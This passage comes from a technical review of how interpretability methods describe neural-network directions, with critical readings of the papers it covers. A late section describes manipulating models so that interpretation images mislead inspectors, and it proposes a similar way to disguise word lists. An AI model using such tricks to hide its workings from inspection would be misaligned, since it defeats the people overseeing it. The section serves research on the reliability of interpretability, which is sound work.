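| Projection and token changes, raw data | 63.0 | 46.6 | 67.4 | 44.3 |
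| All three, raw data | 64.9 | 48.7 | 71.2 | 41.8 |
| All three, descriptions joined | 66.9 | 49.9 | 75.4 | 44.6 |

Of the three single sources, top-activating examples are the best for predicting inputs. Their lead over vocabulary projection ranges from 6.5 points for Gemma-2's residual-stream features to 29.5 points for its MLP features.

The input scores for neurons are much higher than those for autoencoder features, but the two aren't comparable. An autoencoder feature is exactly zero on most texts. If none of the ten sentences activates it, both averages are zero and the description fails, so a useless description would score close to 0%. Neuron activations are rarely exactly zero, so a useless description of a neuron would pass about half the time.

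The output results are less consistent than the paper's summary, which reports an advantage for the output-based methods with every model and feature type. Vocabulary projection beats examples by 7 to 9 points for Gemma-2's residual-stream features and Llama's neurons, but does 7.6 points worse for Llama's residual-stream features. Of three other sets of features, it does slightly worse on two and better on one. Token changes beat examples on six of the seven sets, though by only 0.2 points on one of them. The results therefore support measuring a feature's effects more strongly than projecting it onto the vocabulary.

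Combining sources has the clearest benefit. Giving GPT-4o mini all three kinds of raw data, rather than examples alone, raised the input scores in every column of the first table. Joining the three descriptions gave the best output score for each set of autoencoder features in the second table. For neurons, vocabulary projection alone scored slightly higher, but the difference is within the margin of error.

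Even the better output scores leave many features unexplained. If the judge either recognised the right texts or guessed, a score of 66.9% means it recognised them for about half the features. By the same calculation, descriptions from examples helped with only about 3% of Gemma-2's MLP features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that an MLP layer changes the residual stream gradually, which may make its features harder to steer.

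The output test is also fairly coarse, because the competing texts come from random features. The description "animals" would probably be enough to pick out the texts from a dog feature if the other two features were about finance and computer code. The competing texts for a description such as "black dog" should come from directions for brown dogs and black cats.

The output-based methods require much less computation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that describing all the neurons in Gemma-2 2B from examples takes about 140 times as much computation as vocabulary projection and about 390 times as much as measuring token changes. They assume a modest dataset of 25,000 passages, and a larger one would widen the gap.

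### How the two descriptions relate

The researchers manually compared descriptions from examples with those from vocabulary projection for 100 Gemma-2 features. They considered only descriptions that passed both tests.

| Relation | Share | From examples | From vocabulary projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | Genres of storytelling, such as horror and fantasy | Genres of storytelling, such as horror and suspense |
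| Complementary | 23% | Political events and milestones | Days, weeks and months |
| More abstract | 23% | Bird species and wildlife | Birdwatching and ornithology |
| Unrelated | 13% | Notable places, organisations and events | Self-reflection and purpose |

The complementary pairs are easy to mistake for failures. A blog post by the same researchers, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, explains the feature in the second row. It is most active on words such as "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral", and the tokens it promotes include "week", "day" and "year". The feature plausibly helps the model continue "election" with "year" or "inauguration" with "day". Another feature is active on sentences about competition in business and finance, and steering with it produces text about war. Together, these inputs and outputs suggest that it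 contributes to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

Disagreement between the two lists is therefore weak evidence against either of them, but a reason to look for a link between the input and the output before discarding the direction.

The percentages may not hold for features in general, since they leave out features whose descriptions failed a test. The categories also required judgement. For instance, birdwatching isn't obviously more abstract than bird species.

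### Activating "dead" features

Some autoencoder features, called dead features, have no top-activating examples because nothing in the dataset activates them. They make up as much as 29% of the dictionary in some of Gemma-2's autoencoders. A feature may be dead because it represents nothing, or because the dataset doesn't contain the inputs that would activate it.

Vocabulary projection can still produce words for such a feature, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues used these words to look for inputs that would activate it. They sampled 1,850 features from Gemma-2 2B that Neuronpedia listed as dead and prepared 1,600 inputs for each. Gemini wrote 150 of these as sentences based on the feature's descriptions, and the other 1,450 were token sequences drawn from vocabulary projection and measured token changes. They counted a feature as revived if any input activated it.

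This revived 491 of the residual-stream features (62%) and 85 of the MLP features (9.1%). The 62% figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the sample was split equally between the two types. If 85 is 9.1% of the MLP features, an equal split would make 491 about 53% of the residual-stream features.

One revived feature is a convincing example because its projected words predicted both what activated it and what clamping it did. The words relate to players and games, a sentence about player choices and branching stories activated the feature, and clamping it made the model write about games.

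Most of the revivals are weaker evidence. In 73% of cases, the successful input was only two tokens, a marker for the start of the text and one of the decoded tokens. Such unusual inputs may activate a feature for reasons unrelated to its meaning. With 1,600 attempts, some features would probably also respond by chance. The description of the experiment includes no comparison with random words, so we can't tell how much the decoded words helped. The 70 features activated by Gemini's sentences are better support for the descriptions, since those inputs at least resemble normal text.

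The same experiment with images would use photographs chosen to match a direction's words. It could show what the direction responds to when the original dataset has no suitable photographs.

### Separate scores for input and output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give each feature one score for its relation to the input and another for its effect on the output. Both scores use $\ell$, the 20 tokens that rank highest when the feature is projected onto the vocabulary.

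For the input score, they collect between 20 and 100 sentences that activate the feature and take the most strongly activated token from each. If $T$ is the set of these tokens, the score is the share of them that also appear in the word list:

$$S_{in}=\frac{|\{t\in T: t\in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and strongly amplify the feature. They add ten times the highest activation of any feature at that position. They then find the token in $\ell$ that ranks highest among the model's predictions and calculate

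$$P=\Big(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p$$

where $r$ is that token's rank, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. The output score, $S_{out}$, is the value of $P$ with the intervention minus its value without it. The rank hardly matters in practice, because the term in brackets is close to 1 for any token near the top of a large vocabulary. The score is therefore roughly the increase in probability of the most likely word on the list.

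Two features from Gemma-2 show why the scores are useful. The first, in layer 8, has a list full of variants of "primary". Its input score is 0.82, so it is usually active on that word, but its output score is almost zero. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". The second, in layer 22, has a list of variants of "hair", an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it moderately made the model continue "She saw" with a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

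Both features have clean word lists, but only the second list describes what the feature makes the model write. The researchers found a similar pattern in random samples of 100 features from every layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B. Features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Features in the last third tended to show the reverse, and those in between scored low on both.

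Vocabulary projection may not always describe a direction's output. In early layers, a readable list may show the token the model has just read, which could happen if a token's early-layer vector resembles its row in the unembedding matrix. Such a list can therefore be informative but still a poor guide to steering.

A few features score high on both measures, and they often promote words that commonly follow the word on which they are active. One has "contact" at the top of its list, but steering with it produced "lenses". Another has "missions" at the top and produced "statement". Arad and colleagues checked this with pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance:

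$$\text{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

For features with high input scores, the generated words had higher values with the first word on the list. For features with only a high output score, the average value was negative, probably because these features tend to produce the first word itself, and a word rarely follows itself in normal text.

### Choosing features that can steer

The output score predicts which features are useful for steering. Arad and colleagues steered Gemma-2 with each sampled feature while it continued 50 openings by up to 20 tokens each. They counted how many of the feature's 20 listed tokens appeared in each continuation, and chose the steering strength that best balanced this count against the fluency of the text.

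Without selection, each continuation contained about 0.5 to 0.6 listed tokens on average. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4. A threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the features and raised the average by about 0.4, while removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Keeping only features from late layers raised the average to about 0.8, so the output score adds information beyond layer depth.

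This test is partly circular because the output score and the count use the same 20 tokens. A feature that raises the probability of "hair" after one opening will tend to produce "hair" after others. The test therefore doesn't show that the feature represents the intended concept.

*AXBENCH* (2025), a benchmark for detecting and controlling concepts in language models, provides a more independent test. Another language model judges the steered texts. Arad and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of a concept and a feature from two layers of Gemma-2 9B. The judge rated each text for fluency, the presence of the concept and how well the text followed the instruction. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

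| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features, as reported in *AXBENCH* | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder features, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, a weakly supervised method | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

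Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold gain for their selected features over the scores originally reported in *AXBENCH*. Compared with their own run without selection, the gain is about 1.9 times at layer 20 and 1.2 times at layer 31. The second comparison is a fairer measure of what selection adds because both runs use the same setup.

Such scores can change a lot between runs. At layer 31, the average without selection rose from 0.140 to 0.387 in the rerun, an increase three times as large as the gain from selection in that rerun. Arad and colleagues suggest that they may have sampled different instructions or that the judge's ratings vary.

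Selection also limits the average to concepts for which a feature passed the threshold, while the published scores for the other methods include concepts for which none did. The results support checking a feature's effect before steering with it, but they don't show that every concept has a suitable feature. Asking for the concept in the prompt still works about twice as well.

Descriptions based on examples evidently don't provide this check. Arad and colleagues cite Paulo and colleagues (2024), who found a weak negative correlation between how well a description predicts a feature's activations and how well it predicts the effects of intervening on the feature.

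### Neurons that turn image content into words

In a vision-language model, an intervention can test whether a direction connects what is in the image to what the model writes. In 2023, Schwettmann and colleagues identified neurons that make this connection, using gradients to find those that matter for a caption, and called them multimodal neurons. These neurons are in the language model and can contribute directly to the next word, unlike the neurons in CLIP's image encoder.

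Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, found such neurons without gradients. They studied LLaVA and InstructBLIP, another vision-language model, on photographs from the SBU Captions dataset. When the model was about to write a noun $t$, they gave every feed-forward neuron a contribution score:

$$s = o\,(w_t\cdot d)$$

Here $o$ is the neuron's activation at the last position, $d$ are its output weights, and $w_t$ is the noun's row in the unembedding matrix. The score is the neuron's direct contribution to the noun's logit. A neuron can score high only if it is active and its output weights point towards $w_t$.

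For a photograph of a church in the snow, the neuron with the highest score in LLaVA decoded to "church", "churches" and the German "Kirche". The next one decoded to words about religion. When the researchers chose the most active neurons instead, they got mainly punctuation and fragments, and the gradient method gave mostly unrelated tokens. Across 1,000 photographs, they used BERTScore to measure the similarity between each noun and the decoded words. In LLaVA, their method scored 0.794, the gradient method 0.652 and the most active neurons 0.236.

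The design of this comparison favours their method. The contribution score includes $w_t\cdot d$, which vocabulary projection also uses to rank the noun, so the chosen neurons will tend to have the noun near the top of their word lists. Good word lists therefore don't show that the neurons have anything to do with the image.

Two other checks are more informative. Pan and colleagues selected neurons by their activations at the position where the model writes the noun, then looked at the same neurons' activations on the visual tokens. In one photograph of a man in a yellow hat, the neurons for each noun were most active on the matching part of the picture. They also compared the top 100 neurons for an object's name across five photographs containing that object. All five photographs shared more than 20% of these neurons in LLaVA and, for most nouns, more than 40% in InstructBLIP. Some overlap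 is expected, though, because the model was writing the same word each time.

To test the neurons' effect on the output, the researchers added random noise to the output weights of the top five neurons for a noun. This scrambles the neurons' contribution, whereas ablation would remove it. LLaVA originally described one photograph as a tree with many branches and leaves against a blue sky. After the researchers added noise to the neurons for "leaves", the caption no longer mentioned leaves. Adding noise to the neurons for "sky" likewise removed the mention of the sky. Noise in the neurons for "tree" or "branches" produced nonsense, while noise in five random neurons left the caption unchanged.

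The random neurons are a weak control, however. If $\epsilon$ is the noise added to a neuron's output weights, the residual stream changes by $o\,\epsilon$, so a neuron with little activation adds little noise, whatever it represents. The chosen neurons were active by definition, but most random neurons probably weren't. A better control would use neurons that are equally active but decode to unrelated words. The nonsense captions also suggest that the noise sometimes damages the model generally instead of removing a single concept.

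The researchers' second intervention is more specific. To replace "cat" with "monkey", they changed each neuron's output weights from $d$ to $d'$ by minimising

$$o\,(d'\cdot w_{\text{cat}}-d'\cdot w_{\text{monkey}})+\beta\,\|d'-d\|$$

The first part moves the output weights away from the row for "cat" and towards the row for "monkey", and the second keeps the change small. LLaVA's caption for a photograph of a sleeping cat then became "a white monkey sleeping in a tree". With other targets, InstructBLIP produced captions about a white clock or a white computer sleeping in a tree.

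After the researchers used one photograph to edit "bird" to "cat", LLaVA also called a bird in a second photograph a cat. Its caption for a river without birds stayed the same. This is better evidence than the noise experiment because it shows the neurons affect the chosen word in more than one picture without changing an unrelated caption.

But the "sleeping" clock also shows that the effect is narrow, because the edit changed the object's name while the rest of the caption still described a cat. These neurons may only help the model name something it has already recognised. These captions are all individual examples, so they don't show how often the edits succeed.

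### Steering with multimodal concepts

Parekh and colleagues described their "dog" concepts with both words and images but didn't test whether the concepts affect captions. In 2025, Khayatan and colleagues moved on to steering, using concepts found with K-means.

Adding a K-means centre by itself would push the model towards writing "dog", because each centre includes what all the "dog" vectors share. Subtracting one centre from another avoids this. If $\mu_1$ is the centre for black dogs and $\mu_2$ the centre for brown dogs, a steering vector for changing the colour is

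$$s=\mu_2-\mu_1$$

The shared part cancels, so $s$ mainly contains the difference in colour. K-means can therefore be useful for steering even though its word lists overlap heavily.

The usefulness of such a test depends on the layer. Parekh and colleagues took their main concepts from the end of DePALM's language model, where little or no computation remains before the unembedding matrix. Adding a direction there changes the next word almost exactly as vocabulary projection predicts, so the result would provide little evidence about whether the direction represents something in the image. Adding the direction in an earlier layer, or at the visual tokens, would be more informative because the remaining layers would process the change.

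A good test would also measure more than whether the target word appears. For the colour vector, one could count how many captions change from a black dog to a brown one, how many still mention a dog, and how many captions of photographs without dogs change. If black cars also become brown in the captions, the vector represents colour in general and the label "brown dog" is too narrow.

### Strong steering and unreliable judges

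Steering needs to be strong enough to have a visible effect, but strong steering can give the model hidden vectors unlike any it normally produces. In the "hair" example, too much steering made the model repeat "hair" until the end of the text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated their output test on 800 features with stronger steering, at KL divergences of 0.5 and 1. The scores were similar, but more of the text broke down. For example, one feature for buying things produced long runs of "purchase". They kept the lower strengths because broken text doesn't reflect how the model normally behaves.

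In late layers, strong steering also favours vocabulary projection, because a large enough push always gives the first word on the direction's list the highest score, whatever the model was about to write. In the four-token vocabulary used earlier, a final vector of $(1,3)$ gives scores of 10 for "the" and 2 for "dog". Adding $2u$, with $u=(1,0)$, raises these to 12 and 6, so "the" still ranks first. Adding $10u$ instead raises them to 20 and 22, so "dog" ranks first. The output score of Arad and colleagues uses a strong push, so part of its rise in late layers may come from this effect. Reporting results at several strengths would show whether a direction already works at levels that occur naturally.

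The judges are another source of error. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call their output test fairly noisy, although it holds up reasonably well against human judgement. Three graduate students took the same test on 100 features, and a statistical comparison supported using GPT-4o mini in their place. In a separate check, six graduate students rated descriptions of 100 Gemma-2 features. They also found examples better for inputs and vocabulary projection better for outputs, but projection's advantage on outputs was smaller than in the automatic test. The researchers think people may struggle to notice a feature's effect when it consists of small changes spread over many short texts.

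## Controls with other datasets, random directions and altered models

A clear word list or a consistent set of photographs is good evidence about a direction only if the method rarely produces one for meaningless directions. Researchers can check this by applying the method to random directions or an untrained network. They can also change something that shouldn't affect the meaning, such as the dataset, and see whether the description stays the same.

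### One neuron in three datasets

BERT is a language model that reads a whole sentence at once and computes a vector for each token, instead of continuing the text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences through it, taken from Quora questions, Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they took the last-layer vector of a special token that stands for the whole sentence. They called each of the vector's 768 entries a neuron.

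On the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to represent song titles. Its top-activating sentences asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. On the question-answering passages, the top sentences described events and began with a date, like "On 15 September 1940". In the novels, they described someone taking out an object, such as a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket or a walkie-talkie from a coat. Each list is consistent, so a researcher with only one of these datasets would have had little reason to doubt the result.

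### Random directions look just as meaningful

To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether each set had a pattern. Some sets contained the top-activating sentences for a neuron or for a random direction, and others contained randomly chosen sentences. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from but not how the researchers had chosen them. Two annotators judged each set.

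| Sentences shown | Number of sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top-activating for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Randomly chosen | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Top-activating sentences clearly have more in common than random sentences, so most of the patterns are real. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a pattern is not evidence that a direction has a special role in the model. The patterns also changed with the dataset, with each neuron having an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

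With so few sets, the true rates for neurons and random directions could differ by around 20 percentage points. Neurons are also a weak comparison because they are coordinates of a hidden vector, which in theory have no more significance than any other direction. The study therefore mostly compares one kind of arbitrary direction with another. Directions from dictionary learning might do better, but ten consistent examples would not be enough to show it.

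The last row of the table shows that anyone who interprets directions alone risks finding patterns in random sets. An individual annotator found one about a third of the time, and at least one annotator found one in 52% of the sets.

### Where the patterns come from

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that each dataset covers a narrow part of the language. A simple classifier could usually identify which dataset a sentence came from using its vector, so the datasets occupy different regions of BERT's activation space. The sentences furthest along a given direction therefore come from a different region in each dataset and can have quite different subjects.

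This explains why the patterns differ. The second cause, which explains why there are patterns at all, is that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so sentences form clusters. Suppose a dataset contains 100 clusters, and the positions of their centres along a random direction follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The furthest centre will typically be at about 2.5 and the next at about 2.1. If the sentences within a cluster vary by only 0.1 along the direction, the top ten will probably all come from the furthest cluster and so share a subject, even though the direction was random.

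To test this explanation, the researchers measured the overlap between two sets of similarities: those among a direction's top sentences, and those between each top sentence and its nearest neighbours in the full space. The overlap averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. This difference supports the explanation, but both values are low given a possible maximum of 1, so clusters may account for only some of the patterns.

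Unusual sentences also contribute to the illusion. The 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the others accounted for 48% of all top activations, but removing them, or even the furthest 10%, did not eliminate the illusion.

The third cause is annotator error. One annotator found an average of 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6, so some patterns probably depend more on the annotator than on the sentences.

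The paper also separates three ways in which a model might represent a concept:

- A **global concept** has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, moving along it leads to more sentences about the concept.
- A **dataset-level concept** has a direction that works only in the region occupied by one dataset.
- A **local concept** is a cluster of similar sentences, with no direction along which the concept steadily becomes more common.

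BERT seems to have some global directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences in each dataset into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23–30% of neuron–word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. The same steady rise or fall appeared in all four datasets for only 1.6% of pairs, but that is still about 25 times the rate expected from the single-dataset figures if the datasets were unrelated.

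A description that holds for one dataset can be useful if nobody applies it to others. For example, "black dog" might be the right label for one of Parekh and colleagues' directions among photographs of dogs but the wrong one among photographs of cars. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets and suggest looking for the same illusion with images.

### Autoencoders trained on random networks

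In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter control. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. In one version, all the weights were random but had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. A second kept the trained embedding and unembedding matrices, and a third used the model's weights from before training.

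The language model Llama-3.1-70B described 100 features from each autoencoder using their top-activating texts, then judged from each description whether marked tokens in other texts activated the feature. Random versions of the smallest models had lower description scores than the trained versions, but the gap narrowed as the models grew, and the scores were nearly the same in the largest model studied. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of trained and random versions about equally well in many settings.

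The scores did fall almost to chance in one case, when Heap and colleagues kept the trained network but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

That result suggests what the random networks preserve. Suppose the inputs are sparse combinations $z$ of a set of directions, the columns of $D$, plus some noise $\epsilon$. Multiplying them by any matrix $W$ gives

$$W(Dz+\epsilon) = (WD)z + W\epsilon$$

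which is again a sparse combination, now of the columns of $WD$. An autoencoder may be able to find these columns although $W$ has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues' experiments with small artificial networks suggest that random layers may even make the inputs sparser. They leave open which effect matters more in Pythia.

Many features of the random networks were active on a single token. One was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", in the company name "Stark Raving Solutions" and in "Tony Stark", three texts with nothing else in common.

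To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated the share $p_t$ of a feature's total activation in its top examples that fell on each token $t$, and then the entropy

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log p_t$$

which is 0 if the feature is active on only one token and grows as its activation spreads over more of them. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models it stayed low. Only the trained models had features with both high entropy and accurate descriptions. High entropy alone means little, because features also had high entropy when each token received a new random vector.

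Critics in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* made a similar point. One commenter argued that the scores were close because single-token features are the easiest to describe, and that a trained network also has features that a random one would never have, such as those for a token's position. The commenter still considered the study a valid contribution. The discussion also quotes an earlier Anthropic experiment on a one-layer model with random weights, in which the researchers found many single-token features but could make little sense of the others.

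So the result counts against the average description score more than against sparse autoencoders. Heap and colleagues say they aren't claiming that the autoencoders learn nothing extra from trained models. For images, simple visual properties could have the same effect as single tokens, as colour apparently did in the untrained network that Zimmermann and colleagues tested.

### Random directions in a dictionary

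Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and made parts of the autoencoder random instead. Most of their results come from layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B. They compared an ordinary autoencoder with three restricted versions:

- With a frozen decoder, the directions are random, and training adjusts only when the autoencoder uses them.
- With a frozen encoder, a random projection determines which inputs activate each feature. Training adjusts the threshold and the decoder's directions.
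- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move during training but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The table shows results for one type of autoencoder. Explained variance measures reconstruction quality, with 1 as the maximum. Probing accuracy measures how well the single best feature predicts a concept such as positive sentiment, where guessing gives 0.5. For the editing score, the researchers replaced, for example, the feature activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The score is the average of how often the intended fact (here, the country) changed and how often other facts (such as the language) stayed the same.

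| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Descriptions of the soft-frozen features were also nearly as accurate as descriptions of trained features (0.88 compared with 0.90). The test included texts that activated each feature at varying strengths, so the similar accuracy isn't just an effect of looking at the top examples.

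Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current measures can't show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features, but their evidence is weaker than their summary suggests. An edit that changes nothing would score 0.5 because it would leave every other fact intact, so the frozen decoder's score of 0.554 is only slightly better than making no edit. Across several models and layers, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

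The soft-frozen directions can also be partly learned. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can be $0.8r + 0.6f$, where $r$ is the start and $f$ is a perpendicular direction that the autoencoder has learned. Its cosine with $f$ is then 0.6, compared with about 0.02 for a typical pair of random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions. Good results for these features may therefore come from the learned part. Tightening the limit to 0.95 still allows a cosine of 0.31 with $f$. With that limit, probing accuracy fell only to 0.637 and the editing score to 0.681.

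The frozen encoder is the closest equivalent to Bolukbasi and colleagues' random directions. About 30% of its features had descriptions with an accuracy above 0.7, while annotators found a pattern for 82% of the random directions. The models and tasks were too different for a direct comparison. A likely reason for the gap is that a description has to predict activations, including weak ones, on new texts, whereas a pattern only has to fit ten top examples.

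In a small experiment, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and random autoencoders on CLIP's image encoder. For each feature, they showed photographs from four levels of activation. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 were clearer than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. The team judged clarity by eye and gave no scores.

The random seed, which sets an autoencoder's starting values, can affect which features it finds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained autoencoders on the same model and data with different seeds. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared across different seeds. The others may still describe something real, because there are several ways to divide the same activations into parts. But a feature that appears in only one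 run is poor evidence that the model itself uses that feature.

### Altered models and misleading images

Someone can also change a model so that the images used to interpret its directions are misleading, while its performance stays almost the same. This works differently for real photographs and synthetic images.

Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, changed which real photographs most strongly activate a model's channels. They fine-tuned AlexNet, an image classifier, to keep its predictions close to the original while reducing the activation of each channel in one layer on its ten top photographs. Other photographs replaced all the original ones, and accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. They also designed attacks that move chosen photographs to the top or make a biased model look fairer.

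After such a change, the new top photographs do have the highest activations, but it would be a mistake to infer from them what the channel contributes to the model's predictions.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered InceptionV1 so that synthetic images optimised to activate a unit would be misleading. They added a small circuit that detects whether the input is a photograph or a synthetic image. A unit might still respond to feathers in photographs but respond to doughnuts in synthetic images, so the optimisation produces a picture of a doughnut. Applying this to every unit in the last layer reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Top-activating photographs would reveal the manipulation, because they would still show feathers.

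Even in an unaltered network, synthetic images can cause different activations from real photographs. Geirhos and colleagues made synthetic images for the classes that InceptionV1 recognises and compared their activations with those of photographs. Through the first two-thirds of the network, the activations for a synthetic image of a class differed from those for photographs of that class about as much as the activations for photographs of unrelated classes did. This finding doesn't apply to top-activating photographs.

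Their mathematical argument is relevant to both kinds of image. They prove that knowing where a function is highest and lowest generally isn't enough to predict its other values, even when the function is a neural network. A person who sees only the extremes of a direction's ranking has a similar problem. This fits the results of Zimmermann and colleagues, who found that people's accuracy fell sharply on less extreme photographs.

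Both attacks require access to the model's weights and intent to mislead, so they don't show how often ordinary models produce misleading images. They matter most when a regulator inspects a model that somebody else has trained. A similar attack on word lists should be possible, though neither study tested one. A developer could add a component pointing towards "cat" to a dog direction in an early layer and have a later layer subtract it. The direction's word list would then start with "cat", but the model would still write "dog".

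### A matching control for word lists

Both Heap and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues scored descriptions based on activating texts, so their results don't show how often a meaningless direction would have a clear word list. To find out, a researcher could project many random directions onto the vocabulary, mix the resulting word lists with those of learned directions, and have people or a judge model rate how clear each list is without knowing which kind of direction it came from.

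The random directions should have the same norm as the learned ones if the size of the scores matters. The norm doesn't affect the order of the words, because doubling $u$ doubles every entry of $W_U u$. Realistic statistics matter more for the order. Korznikov and colleagues drew some of their frozen directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the model's activations, which would also work here.

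Random directions may produce sensible lists more often than expected, for the same reason as in BERT. Related tokens such as "dog" and "dogs" may have similar rows in the unembedding matrix. Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens whose scores on a random direction follow a bell curve. The top token will typically score about 4.2 standard deviations above the mean, and a token needs about 3.4 to reach the top 15. If "dog" ranks first and its scores across random directions have a correlation of 0.7 with those of "dogs", then "dogs" has about a one-in-four chance of also reaching the top 15. For an unrelated token, the chance is about 1 in 3,000. Two or three related words in a list may therefore be weak evidence that a direction has a meaning.

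A larger dictionary will also contain more convincing examples by chance. If 1% of random directions had convincing lists, a dictionary of 100,000 meaningless directions would contain about 1,000 convincing examples to publish.

A second control tests whether a direction's words and images belong together. For $K$ directions with word lists $T_k$ and image sets $X_k$, and a measure of fit $s$ such as CLIPScore, one would calculate

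$$\Delta=\frac{1}{K}\sum_k s(T_k,X_k)-\frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{k\ne j}s(T_k,X_j)$$

The first term is the average fit of the real pairs, and the second is the average fit of the shuffled pairs. Suppose that in a dictionary for "dog", the real pairs score 0.62, the shuffled pairs 0.60 and random words 0.52. Then 0.08 of the 0.10 advantage over random words would come from the shared subject of dogs, and only 0.02 from the individual concepts. The random-word and noise-image baselines that Parekh and colleagues used can't separate these two parts.

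Two recent studies include part of this control. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) tested descriptions from vocabulary projection by mixing a feature's steered texts with those of two random features, a form of shuffling for outputs. Avrahamy and colleagues (2026) compared their vocabulary channels with a random baseline, and the baseline did much worse. Both used text-only models, so neither tested whether a direction's words fit its own images better than another direction's.
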